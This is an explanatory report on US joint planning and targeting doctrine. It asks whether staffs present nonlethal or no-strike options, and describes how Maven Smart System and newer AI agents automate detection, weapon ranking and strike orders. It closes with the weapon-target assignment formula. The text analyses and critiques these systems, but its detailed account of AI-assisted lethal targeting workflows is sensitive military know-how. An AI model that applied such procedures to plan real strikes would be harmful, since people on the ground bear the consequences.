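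The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staffs to wargame each course of action (COA) against at least the enemy's most likely response and its most dangerous one. Every friendly COA must face the same enemy responses, or the later comparison is not valid. If a COA needs major changes, the players stop, revise it and start again. They avoid comparing friendly COAs with each other during the game so that nobody becomes attached to a favourite.

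Wargaming one COA at the joint task force level may take six to eight hours, so a single team that wargames three COAs one after another may need 18 to 24 hours.

In step 5 the staff rates each COA against criteria such as surprise, flexibility, risk, time and casualties. The commander and staff choose the criteria and define them before the comparison begins. JP 5-0's chart of possible criteria has no separate entry for harm to civilians, so a commander who wants to compare COAs on that basis has to add it.

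The Joint Chiefs of Staff give an example table in which an intelligence staff compares a frontal attack with an envelopment, an attack around the enemy's flank. The envelopment wins four to two on six equally weighted criteria, including terrain, weather and surprise. If the commander tripled the weight of the two criteria that favor the frontal attack, the frontal attack would win six to four. The Joint Chiefs call the comparison subjective and warn staffs against making it a strictly mathematical process. They say the table mainly helps the staff explain to the commander why it prefers one course of action.

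The staff then presents the COAs, the results of the wargames and its recommendation. The commander has six choices:

- accept the recommended COA
- accept it with changes
- choose a different COA
- combine several into a new one
- reject them all and return to an earlier step
- put off the decision and consult others

Sometimes the right COA depends on how a crisis develops. A commander may then send two or more valid COAs to a higher authority, which approves one when the circumstances become clear.

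### How firm is the requirement?

The strongest wording applies to the combatant commands, the US commands that are each responsible for a region or a function such as cyberspace. In their summary of changes for the 2017 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff refer to a "requirement to provide multiple feasible options" at this level, to support decisions by the Chairman and the Secretary of Defense. According to a 2017 article from NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, contingency plans, which prepare for a possible crisis, should contain several options at the strategic level so that leaders can escalate, or de-escalate and return to everyday operations.

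At the highest level of planning, an "option" can be broader than a course of action. Combatant commanders normally develop military options in combination with nonmilitary ones, so that the President can use diplomacy or economic pressure as well as force. This is the level at which doctrine most clearly expects someone to present an alternative to violence.

The wording is looser for other headquarters. The statement that staffs "usually" develop two or three COAs describes normal practice, and the warning about time gives a hurried staff a reason to develop only one. The rules about quality are firmer than the rule about number, because COAs "must" be valid and "must" be substantially distinguishable from each other.

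The Joint Staff's December 2020 edition of JP 5-0 kept the seven steps and the five tests. The softer description of doctrine as "official advice" had applied since 1 January 2019, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's public web page, *Joint Publications Planning Series*. The page does not date the current edition of JP 5-0, so there may be one later than 2020.

### What the commander sees for a single target

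Three kinds of alternative are easy to confuse, because staff officers may call any of them an option.

| | Course of action | Weaponeering solution | Engagement option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A whole mission | One target or one aimpoint | One target, usually in dynamic targeting |
| Content | Forces, tasks, sequence, purpose and risks | The type and quantity of means needed for an effect | A means of acting now, checked against restrictions and risk |
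| Radar example | Fly around the town | Two guided bombs | Divert a jamming aircraft that is already in the air |
| Number expected | Usually two or three | "Several", in order of effectiveness | More than one, with no figure given |
| How they have to differ | Main effort, manoeuvre, mechanism and so on | No rule | No rule |
| Who chooses | The commander | Component planners, when they assign forces | An officer with authority to approve the engagement |

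JP 3-60 has no equivalent of the "distinguishable" test. COA 1 and COA 2 in the radar example don't qualify as separate courses of action, but they would count as two weaponeering solutions.

In phase 4 of the targeting cycle, the JFC approves, rejects or amends the draft joint integrated prioritized target list (JIPTL). This decision is also narrower than the one in step 6 of planning, where the staff presents the alternative COAs side by side, including those it does not recommend. In phase 4, component planners brief the JFC only on "the recommended plan" and explain why they chose those targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's text does not require the staff to prepare a second plan.

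If planners find in phase 4 that the force cannot engage a target or create the desired effect, they tell the component commander, who can change the desired effect, "seek different means to achieve the objective", or accept that the force will not meet the objective in this cycle. The component commander can also ask the JFC to change the objective or the priorities. This is the closest phase 4 comes to a search for a non-strike option, but it begins only when the original proposal fails, so planners have no reason to look for one if a bomb is available and would work.

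Officers can also stop a strike at other points in the cycle, for example when a match proves unfeasible in phase 3 or the target has moved by phase 5. Intelligence agencies can object in phase 2 that the strike would lose them a source, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say the agencies should be able to object again before the decision, especially if considerable time has passed. None of these checks requires anyone to present the commander with a non-strike option. A veto would protect the houses near the radar but leave the transports with no way through, while two hours of jamming would protect the houses and let the transports pass.

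In JP 3-60, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders about taking targets off a list, because removing one that seems isolated may make the whole list ineffective and force the staff to find a different set. This is sound advice about targets that work as a system. If bombing three of four bridges leaves the enemy a crossing, the fourth matters as much as the others. But the passage has no matching caution about adding a target, so an officer who wants to remove one has more to justify.

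This arrangement is reasonable in part because a target list can be long, and writing up a non-strike option for every target would leave the staff less time to check the targets. The staff has also already compared whole COAs, and it builds the list to carry out the one the commander chose. This defence works when the planners could foresee the choice between striking a target and using another option. But a commander may choose a COA that calls for control of the air in the north without anyone knowing that one of the radars stands 150 metres from houses. The defence also works less well for targets of opportunity, which nobody selected in advance.

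### Branches in dynamic targeting

Dynamic targeting offers more explicit ways to avoid a strike, most of them in its first step, "find". Suppose an aircraft's camera picks up a truck carrying a long tube. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give five possible outcomes for such a detection:

- The truck matches a target that the staff has already planned for. The staff validates it and confirms the planned action, or changes or cancels the mission.
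- The truck may be a target that needs quick action, so the staff continues with dynamic targeting.
- The truck may be a target but can wait, so the staff passes it to deliberate targeting.
- Nobody can yet tell what the truck is, so the sensors keep looking.
- The truck is not a target. The staff discards the detection or, if the law or the rules of engagement protect the truck, enters it on the no-strike list.

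The last three outcomes all mean no strike for now. They depend on what the truck is and how urgent it is, not on whether a strike is the best response. Once the staff has identified a mobile missile launcher that is about to move, the "find" step has no branch that leads to a nonlethal action, so that option has to come up three steps later.

The step called "target" begins after the staff has fixed the target's location and started tracking it. Operations staff check that the target meets the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They match the available forces to the desired effect, resolve restrictions, assess the risk and draw up engagement options. Someone then recommends one option, and an officer with the authority to decide selects one.

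Of the six steps, this step offers the best opening for a nonlethal option, because it involves choosing among several options. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as the step in which the force decides to engage the target "in some manner", which could include jamming the launcher's communications. But that description assumes an engagement. The step's flow chart labels the choice "select attack option", and the listed outputs include approval of the engagement but not a decision to leave the target alone. An officer can still decline to act, and the director of an operations centre should weigh that choice, but nobody has to prepare inaction as an option with its own risks and benefits.

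### What time pressure removes

In planning, a commander who is short of time can ask for fewer COAs or have the staff test them against fewer enemy responses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that in a fast-moving situation a formal written estimate may be impractical and a conference of commanders may have to replace it. Comparison between COAs is the first thing lost. A single remaining COA may still pass the tests for adequacy, feasibility, acceptability and completeness, but the test for distinguishability can't be applied because there is no other COA to compare it with.

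In dynamic targeting, the force can act against a target only during its window of vulnerability. The "target" step has many requirements and can take a long time, so staffs start parts of it early and run them in parallel. The process is shortest when the system that detects the target can also attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "find" and "fix" may then happen almost together, and that the later steps may need only a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". One armed aircraft may be able to carry out all six steps.

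Dynamic targeting favours whatever the aircraft overhead is carrying. Suppose a launcher will be in the open for 12 minutes, the aircraft overhead can fire a missile in two, and the nearest jamming aircraft is 25 minutes away. Jamming is no longer feasible, so the staff doesn't need to reject it. It would have been feasible if someone had put a jamming aircraft on station that morning. The JFC's guidance from the earlier phases also governs dynamic targeting, so a commander can position nonlethal means and approve their use before any target appears.

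In 74 simulation sessions, researchers varied the time and information available to 29 Israeli Air Force commanders. Time pressure usually made their decisions worse. Complete information usually helped, but mid-level field commanders did no better with it when they were under time pressure. The experiment varied information rather than the number of options, so it is only indirect evidence about courses of action. Still, it suggests that more options may do little to help an officer who has no time to read them.

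### Do several COAs produce better decisions?

Advocates of comparing COAs say it exposes risks a staff would otherwise miss. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that a red cell trying to win will find a plan's weaknesses before a real enemy does, and that wargaming produces ideas that might not emerge otherwise. Defenders of the Army's similar procedure, the military decision-making process, add that intuition is prone to bias, and that working through the steps counteracts this bias and prepares commanders to use their intuition well once the fighting starts.

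The best-known critic is Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions. He and his colleagues found that experienced people seldom compare options. They recognize a situation as a familiar type, think of an action that usually works, and imagine how it would play out. If they foresee a problem, they change the action to fix it, and if they can't, they consider another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

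In ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, a memoir, the former Marine officer John Schmitt recalls that by the time he was a captain he was confident that the military decision-making process "was not the answer", but he had nothing to put in its place. In 1990 he read an article by Klein in an Army journal that put his doubts into words.

Schmitt and Klein later turned the idea into the recognitional planning model. The commander, alone or with a few key officers, identifies a preferred COA while the staff is still analysing the mission. The staff then tests that COA, fills in the details and wargames it. If the COA holds up, it becomes the plan, with no separate steps for comparison and approval. If the staff comes across a COA that looks much better, it imagines what would happen under each instead of scoring them on a list of criteria.

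Critics of the multiple-COA rule also complain that a staff that already knows which COA it wants can satisfy the rule by adding two weak "throwaway" COAs that nobody expects the commander to choose. This complaint rests on officers' experience, and the trials described here did not measure how common the practice is. Klein and Schmitt did report that most command-post staffs ignored the official procedure during operations, and even in exercises unless someone was checking.

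Some of the evidence for Klein's view comes from outside the military. Klein and colleagues found in an experiment that skilled chess players usually thought of a good move first. Later researchers found that when skilled people dropped their first idea for another, the replacement tended to be worse. But a chess player has seen thousands of similar positions and learns quickly whether a move worked. A staff planning against an unfamiliar enemy, or considering a cyber operation for the first time, lacks that experience.

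A Swedish trial is more relevant because it compared two methods using military planners. Division-level planning groups in the Swedish Army used either a version of the recognitional model or the army's own version of the standard process. The recognitional groups planned about 20 per cent faster. Their plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation, while the other groups tended to follow doctrinal templates too closely. The Swedish Army later adopted a version of the model. The trial is good evidence that a staff short of time can skip comparing courses of action without producing a worse plan. It is weaker evidence about what a staff could do with several days, and a bold plan may carry risks that nobody has examined.

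In 2003 the US Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tried the model in a two-week experiment. It assembled a brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving officers, trained them for two days and had them plan for five. They worked through an opening scenario set around the Caspian Sea, three variations on offensive operations and a day of stability and support operations. Researchers observed the staff, handed out questionnaires and interviewed key members. The participants estimated that the model took at least 30 per cent less time than the standard process, and several said they already worked that way. They also felt they rushed the mission analysis to get to the course of action.

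The 30 per cent figure is weak evidence. No second staff planned the same operations by the standard method, so the figure is the participants' guess about a process they were not using. Some of the model's developers also wrote the trial's manual and helped observe it.

There is less trial evidence in favour of comparing several COAs. One detailed defence of the Army's process assesses it against the Army's historical doctrine and the known biases of human decision-making, but does not measure how well staffs perform with it. Klein and colleagues say that research gives little support to the assumption that comparing several COAs leads to a better one. Klein and colleagues have the stronger case on the narrow question of speed and quality for experienced tactical staffs.

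The case for refining a single option is weaker at the combatant commands, where the decision-maker is often not the planner. Commanders can rely on recognition when they have seen similar situations before. A Secretary of Defense may have seen none, and needs the alternatives on paper to know they exist. Refining only one option would strengthen the plan but leave the Secretary with less choice.

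The other difficulty is that people recognize what they already know. If an officer hears "target" and thinks of an object to destroy, as the Joint Staff's trainers described, the first idea will probably be a strike, and refining it will probably produce a better-planned strike. A serious second COA could correct this.

The recognitional model includes a safeguard called the PreMortem, in which the staff imagines that the plan has failed and explains why. The staff at Fort Leavenworth found it so useful that they insisted on one in every round of planning and held it earlier each time. In the radar example, the staff might well bring up the damaged houses and the anger in the town during a PreMortem. But they would be looking for flaws in the plan at hand, so someone who knew what a jamming aircraft can do would still have to suggest jamming the radar.

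## Which targeting steps does current software perform?

In public demonstrations of Maven Smart System (MSS), an operator can go from an object in a video feed to a strike order without leaving the program. The software detects the object, ranks the weapons that could hit it and passes on the order, while people confirm the target and approve the strike. The demonstrations do not show some of the work that doctrine places between detection and attack, such as studying a target's vulnerabilities and estimating effects. Staffs may do that work elsewhere in the software or outside it.

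### What doctrine said about automation in 2018

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's JP 3-60 devotes Appendix B to targeting automation, which it calls "decision support technology". It urges commanders to automate the steps of the targeting cycle "where possible" but still insists on careful analysis. It also warns staffs not to rely on automation for targeting expertise, because targeteers still have to understand the underlying concepts.

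The Joint Chiefs of Staff use weather data to illustrate the danger of passing data directly between machines. A planner may use an automated forecast without knowing its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has checked it, and the commander could then make a risky decision based on wrong or outdated information. The Joint Chiefs advise staffs to ask specialists whether automated data suit the task.

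In 2018 software supported many parts of the targeting process, but no single tool covered all of it. The Modernized Integrated Database held the national target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of target files. The Joint Targeting Toolbox helped staffs develop targets, carry out weaponeering and nominate targets "for attack". Separate weaponeering programs used approved munitions data to find efficient pairings of weapon and aircraft. Another tool supplied annotated images.

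The older systems also covered only facilities at first, and later added doctrine's other target types: people, equipment, organizations and virtual targets. A database limited to facilities has no entry for a militia leader, so a planner has nowhere to record a proposed meeting with one.

Most of the tools that Appendix B describes store, retrieve or calculate what a targeteer asks for, and the appendix does not mention artificial intelligence. MSS combines many of these functions and adds models that pick out objects for the targeteer to look at.

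### One target through Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over as the main company involved. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, which includes separate software for recognizing objects in images, while Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform on which people use the results. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public account of MSS. This 2026 guide from a Washington think tank draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and interviews in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

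Much of what the public knows about the screens comes from a demonstration on 12 March 2026, when Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke at a Palantir conference. Together with the other public accounts, it gives this sequence:

1. *Detection.* Video from a drone or satellite enters the system, and a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target. In 2024 US Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 sources of data.
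2. *Human validation.* An analyst looks at the box and confirms or corrects the label.
3. *Nomination.* The operator moves the detection into a targeting workflow. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, a critical article, quotes Stanley describing the action as "left click, right click, left click".
4. *Ranked strike assets.* The software lists the nearby assets that could carry out the strike, and the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In Stanley's demonstration the best asset was a .50-calibre machine gun on a Stryker armoured vehicle.
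5. *The order.* The operator selects an asset and orders the strike. With Army artillery, once a person has approved, MSS sends the target data and the fire order to the system that controls the guns, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
6. *The view of the result.* The operator watches the strike's effects through the same kinds of video feed.

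Stanley said that staffs had previously needed eight or nine systems for this work and had moved detections between them by hand.

In the second step, an analyst validates a detection by confirming that the object in the box is, say, a rocket launcher. Under doctrine, validating a target also means checking it against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement. Public descriptions of Stanley's demonstration do not show where an operator does this.

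But staffs have done it while using MSS. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) studies Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Participants practised identifying possible targets, filtering them for lawfulness and validity, and ranking those that remained before assigning any to a firing unit. The software sent each request up the chain of command for approval. A short demonstration at a company's conference may have left these steps out.

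How much a person has to do also depends on how a military sets up the software. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. They described a set-up in which the system connects the sensor to the weapon after a person approves the target. In one example, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. The company's UK defence lead said the customer decides how far to automate, within legal limits. These are a seller's claims about what its platform can do, and they don't show how US forces have configured MSS.

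### Where the screens fit in the targeting cycle

Stanley's sequence looks most like dynamic targeting, but the screens also cover tasks that deliberate targeting spreads over several phases. In the table, "performed" means the software carries out the task, even if a person confirms the result. "Compressed" means people still do the task, but the software shortens it.

| Phase | Task | Screen or function in MSS | Status |
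|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Set priorities and authorized actions | None | Not shown in public sources |
| 2. Target development | Find and label objects | Yellow box in the video feed | Performed |
| 2. Target development | Study the target's role in the enemy's system | None | Not shown in public sources |
| 2. Target development | Nominate the target | Clicks that start a targeting workflow | Compressed |
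| 3. Capabilities analysis | Identify the target's vulnerabilities | None | Not shown in public sources |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match an asset to the target | Ranked list of strike assets | Performed |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Estimate effects and collateral damage | None | Not shown in public sources |
| 4. Commander's decision | Approve or reject the strike | Request sent up the chain of command | Compressed |
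| 5. Execution | Send the order to the unit | Strike order | Performed |
| 6. Assessment | Observe and record damage | Video feed and stored damage reports | Compressed |
| 6. Assessment | Judge whether the result served the objective | None | Not shown in public sources |

The tasks marked "performed" rely mostly on data a machine can measure or look up, such as shapes in an image, positions and fuel. The missing tasks require somebody to say what the target is for and what should change. In the earlier radar example, a vision model could put a box around the antenna, and the ranking could show which aircraft would arrive first. But nothing in the public sequence connects the list of assets to the joint force commander's (JFC's) aim of two hours of safe passage.

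The system may perform some tasks that are not shown, because much of it is classified. Palantir's documents list "target management" and "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among the platform's basic capabilities, and either heading could cover some of these tasks.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes another Palantir application, Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses. Its optional AI tools search documents and other unstructured data for signs that civilians or civilian infrastructure are at risk. Palantir's engineers argue that targeteers can't search this material by hand in the time they have. The company demonstrated the function in June 2025. A staff could use it to learn that people have moved back into a building, but finding that information is only the first step in a collateral damage estimate.

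### The air component still uses spreadsheets

The phrase "all from one system" describes Army artillery better than air power. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined the 72-hour air tasking cycle and found that, in recent practice, staffs have built the joint integrated prioritized target list (JIPTL) mainly in Excel and PowerPoint. Commands keep separate copies, which become inconsistent over time. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, an officer with yesterday's spreadsheet may still plan to bomb it.

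They propose software for this cycle and judge how well AI would suit each stage. AI could merge the target data into one shared record. They consider it "unlikely to reliably perform" weaponeering and leave that to experienced people, though AI could gather the information those people need. They think AI is best suited to allocation, the scheduling of aircraft and weapons across all the missions, because delivery companies already solve similar problems. The software could produce the orders almost automatically.

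The complete tool doesn't exist, and the two researchers acknowledge that classification limits what they know about systems in use. Their judgment on weaponeering still deserves weight because they are enthusiasts for military AI and have studied MSS closely. Under doctrine, weaponeering is also the step where staffs should not arbitrarily exclude a capability. If people keep doing weaponeering while software speeds up the stages before and after it, they may come under pressure to finish it faster.

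Faster scheduling could also help nonlethal options. The target list now closes 36 hours before the missions begin because each late change forces many others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software to work out those changes so that commanders can add urgent targets. The same calculation could let planners add a jamming aircraft late, although Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention electronic warfare only as support for other missions.

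### What officials call a "course of action"

Stanley said in March 2026 that MSS went from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action" and then to carrying it out. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, such a course of action contains the direction of attack, the munitions and other data that the strike unit needs. The software also identifies the friendly unit in the best position to attack.

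Sending a Stryker to fire on a vehicle would not count as a course of action (COA) in JP 5-0, where the term covers a whole mission. It may be feasible and acceptable, but it doesn't address the commander's objectives, so a staff could not judge whether it is adequate or complete. Hitting the same vehicle with artillery would not be a distinguishable alternative.

In doctrinal terms, Stanley described an engagement option rather than a course of action. A commander who hears that the software has produced three courses of action may assume that the staff has compared three ways of accomplishing the mission, when they have only compared three ways of hitting one target.

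Some tools on the platform may work at the mission level. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists creating, modelling, testing and prioritizing COAs among the tasks that AI-enabled tools in MSS support or perform. Modelling and testing sound like the wargaming step in joint planning, but RUSI places them within the targeting cycle, where "COA" may again mean a plan for a single strike.

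### What language models add

The models that draw yellow boxes work on images. Large language models, which work mainly on text, add two functions, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They can answer an analyst's questions in ordinary language, which includes helping to interpret the enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models.

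Palantir supplies these functions through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list separate tools for working with uploaded documents, building interactive assistants and creating functions without writing code. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is slow administrative work.

The evidence for the more ambitious uses varies in quality. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action, but the scenario was invented and the features were still planned. In March 2026, Palantir described an assistant that took in drone detections and recommended next steps. Batir's account is better evidence because he worked on the programme, but he described what the models can do, not how often staffs use them that way.

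Klare reports that the system, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, could produce lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it could go through the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. In doctrine, the JFC's next round of guidance also draws on those reports. If new lists arrive that quickly, staffs may start work on them before the commander has reconsidered what the operation needs.

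Language models might also help with nonlethal planning by searching intelligence reports for vulnerabilities that a busy analyst would miss. These reports can record a quarrel between two enemy commanders or a unit's dependence on one supplier, which an image of a vehicle would not reveal. The public demonstrations of MSS do not show anyone using it this way.

It is unclear which language model MSS uses now. Claude was the first model from a leading AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded contract terms that allowed "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. President Trump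 also gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Klare wrote in May 2026 that the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role. CSIS is more cautious, noting that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had agreed to provide models on classified networks but that nobody had said which of them, if any, would run in MSS. In September, Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reported that tools from OpenAI and xAI had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, a portal for Pentagon staff that is separate from MSS. A replacement model may rank targets or propose actions differently, so tests of MSS with Claude would not establish how it behaves with another model.

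### Tools announced in 2026

In the March demonstration, an operator started the process by choosing a detection. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a newer project, Agent Network, that would search for developments without waiting for a request. It is a set of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building the network with three US combatant commands.

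The Pentagon states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Pentagon does not define an "option", which could be a new target, a weapon for a known target or a plan for a mission. Even if a commander makes every decision, the agents will influence which developments the commander hears about first and which choices are presented with them.

The announced capability still has to go through testing, and some people in the field doubt that the Pentagon can supervise it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes the founder of an AI company who had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but who warned that they cannot tell when they are going wrong unless people set them up carefully. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told the outlet that tracking every agent's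 performance was a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Omega, software from the start-up Smack Technologies, is meant for planning over a longer period. Military Times (2026) describes a 14-minute company video in which a commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects units and boundaries, and Omega then generates plans. Smack's chief executive, Andy Markoff, said Omega works out how to sequence strikes over a month or two to wear down an enemy force, and gives the commander several options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The Next Web's *Smack Technologies raises $61m* reports that Omega uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score.

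A two-month sequence of strikes comes closer to JP 5-0's idea of a COA than a single Stryker attack. But the evidence is a marketing video and an interview, and in September 2026 the company was still moving from prototype to production. Markoff said users also want help coordinating humanitarian efforts, which the company was adding to the product but its contracts had not focused on.

Markoff's reason for building Omega includes a case for leaving some targets alone. As a Marine officer near Mosul in 2016, he had thousands of possible targets and too few munitions, so he kept asking whether a target was worth the weapon. Software that counts munitions can recommend holding fire for the same reason, but only to save them for better targets. It would not recommend this to a staff with plenty of munitions.

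### How fast, and how widely used

In the best-known comparison involving MSS, Probasco reported in August 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps had used it to match the performance of the US targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later dated the achievement to 2022. The first experiment, in August 2020, had not gone especially well.

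The comparison is between a war in Iraq and the Scarlet Dragon exercise, which began with simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. Probasco interviewed participants and attended one event, but did not publish how anyone measured performance or what work the 2,000 people in Iraq did. The figure is good evidence that MSS removes a great deal of manual work, but it does not establish that 20 people gave each target the same scrutiny as the larger staff.

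The corps commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, so they had less reason to work on widening the range of options. Army leaders also set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour. Probasco describes these decisions as "choosing and dismissing targets", so a decision to leave a target alone counts towards the goal. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

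Later claims about speed are harder to check. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase.

MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Every combatant command now uses the system. It has also spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting, so many of these users may never nominate a target.

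The Pentagon is making MSS permanent. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Public reports do not confirm that the Pentagon met this deadline. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

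Access to MSS has widened within the Marine Corps. In August 2025 the service bought a licence that covered listed commands on the military's secret-level network, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS*. An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened MSS to every command, including the reserves, on any network Marines may use, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. About 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training event. Some of that use is routine, since the service now files its situation reports through a Maven application.

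### Does the software free people to think?

The developers' main argument is that targeting staffs used to spend their time on the wrong work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that before this technology people spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. When software does the first search and combines the sources on one map, analysts can concentrate on the objects that need expert review. CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

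The first half of that argument is convincing. Copying coordinates from one screen to another doesn't require an officer, and each copy risks an error. An analyst could use the hours saved to consider whether jamming would achieve the objective.

The staffing figures give some reason to doubt that staffs use the saved time for deeper analysis. If Cukor's 3 per cent had applied to the 2,000 people in the Iraq comparison, their analysis would have equalled the work of 60 full-time people. A cell of 20 can do the work of at most 20, even if the software does all the collecting. Both figures are rough, and many of the 2,000 may have had other jobs. But the Army cannot use the same saved hour both to deepen analysis and to reduce staff, and supporters most often cite the smaller staff.

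Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco likewise think that leaders who watch software gather information in seconds may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgment still needs. They also cite research linking heavy reliance on AI tools with weaker critical thinking, and warn that officers may stop cross-checking information if they believe the system has already done so.

Training is also under time pressure. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes plans in early 2026 for a standard eight-hour operator course. The officer in charge of the training plan said the system was spreading so fast that instruction had to come as quickly as possible. Eight hours may be enough to learn the interface, but staffs will have to learn elsewhere the expertise that, according to Appendix B, they should not hand over to automation, such as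 knowing what a radar crew will do when its screen fills with noise.

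## Can a weapon-pairing algorithm represent a nonlethal option or a decision not to strike?

An algorithm that pairs weapons with targets can represent using a jammer or leaving the target alone, but only if its designers include those options and score them on something other than destruction. Nobody outside the programme can check whether the designers of Maven Smart System (MSS) did so, because its pairing formula is not public. The formulas in other fielded US systems are not public either. CSIS describes an algorithm in MSS that can "propose and rank candidate assets for a given strike", which suggests that the ranking starts after somebody has decided to strike.

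The nearest public equivalent is the weapon-target assignment problem, a textbook exercise. It shows what this kind of method can represent, but it does not describe MSS.

### The textbook problem

The problem comes from operations research, the mathematics of allocating limited resources. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, trace work on it to the 1950s, including a 1958 paper by Manne. A planner has several weapons and several targets, and wants to leave as little of the enemy's value standing as possible:

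$$\text{minimize } \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to } \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every } i, \quad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$$

- $i$ stands for a weapon and $j$ for a target.
- $V_j$ is the value the planner gives to target $j$.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys target $j$ if the force uses it there.
- $x_{ij}$ is the planner's choice: 1 if weapon $i$ goes to target $j$, and 0 if it does not.
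- $\sum$ means "add up" and $\prod$ means "multiply together".
- The condition after "subject to" means that the force can use each weapon at most once.

The term $1-p_{ij}$ is the target's chance of surviving one weapon. If a weapon goes elsewhere, its exponent is 0, which makes its term 1 and leaves the product unchanged. The product is therefore the target's chance of surviving every weapon sent against it, provided that the weapons succeed or fail independently.

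Suppose a radar is worth 10 and a bomb has a 0.7 chance of destroying it. Without a strike, the surviving value is 10. One bomb reduces the expected surviving value to 10 × 0.3 = 3, a gain of 7, and a second reduces it to 0.9, a gain of another 2.1. Each extra bomb gains less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. Under the basic formula, then, holding back a weapon that has some chance of destroying something of value never scores better than using it.

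In the basic formula, a valuable target can still escape attack, but only when weapons are short. If the force has one bomb and a second target is worth 20, using the bomb there gains 14, while using it on the radar gains only 7, so the algorithm leaves the radar alone. With two bombs, it would attack both targets, because one bomb on each gains 21, while two on the more valuable target gain 18.2.

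Computing time is a poor reason to leave a few jammers off the list, even though large versions of the problem are hard to solve exactly. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues found exact solutions for problems with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly optimal solutions for 200 of each within a few seconds.

### One radar, several ways of keeping score

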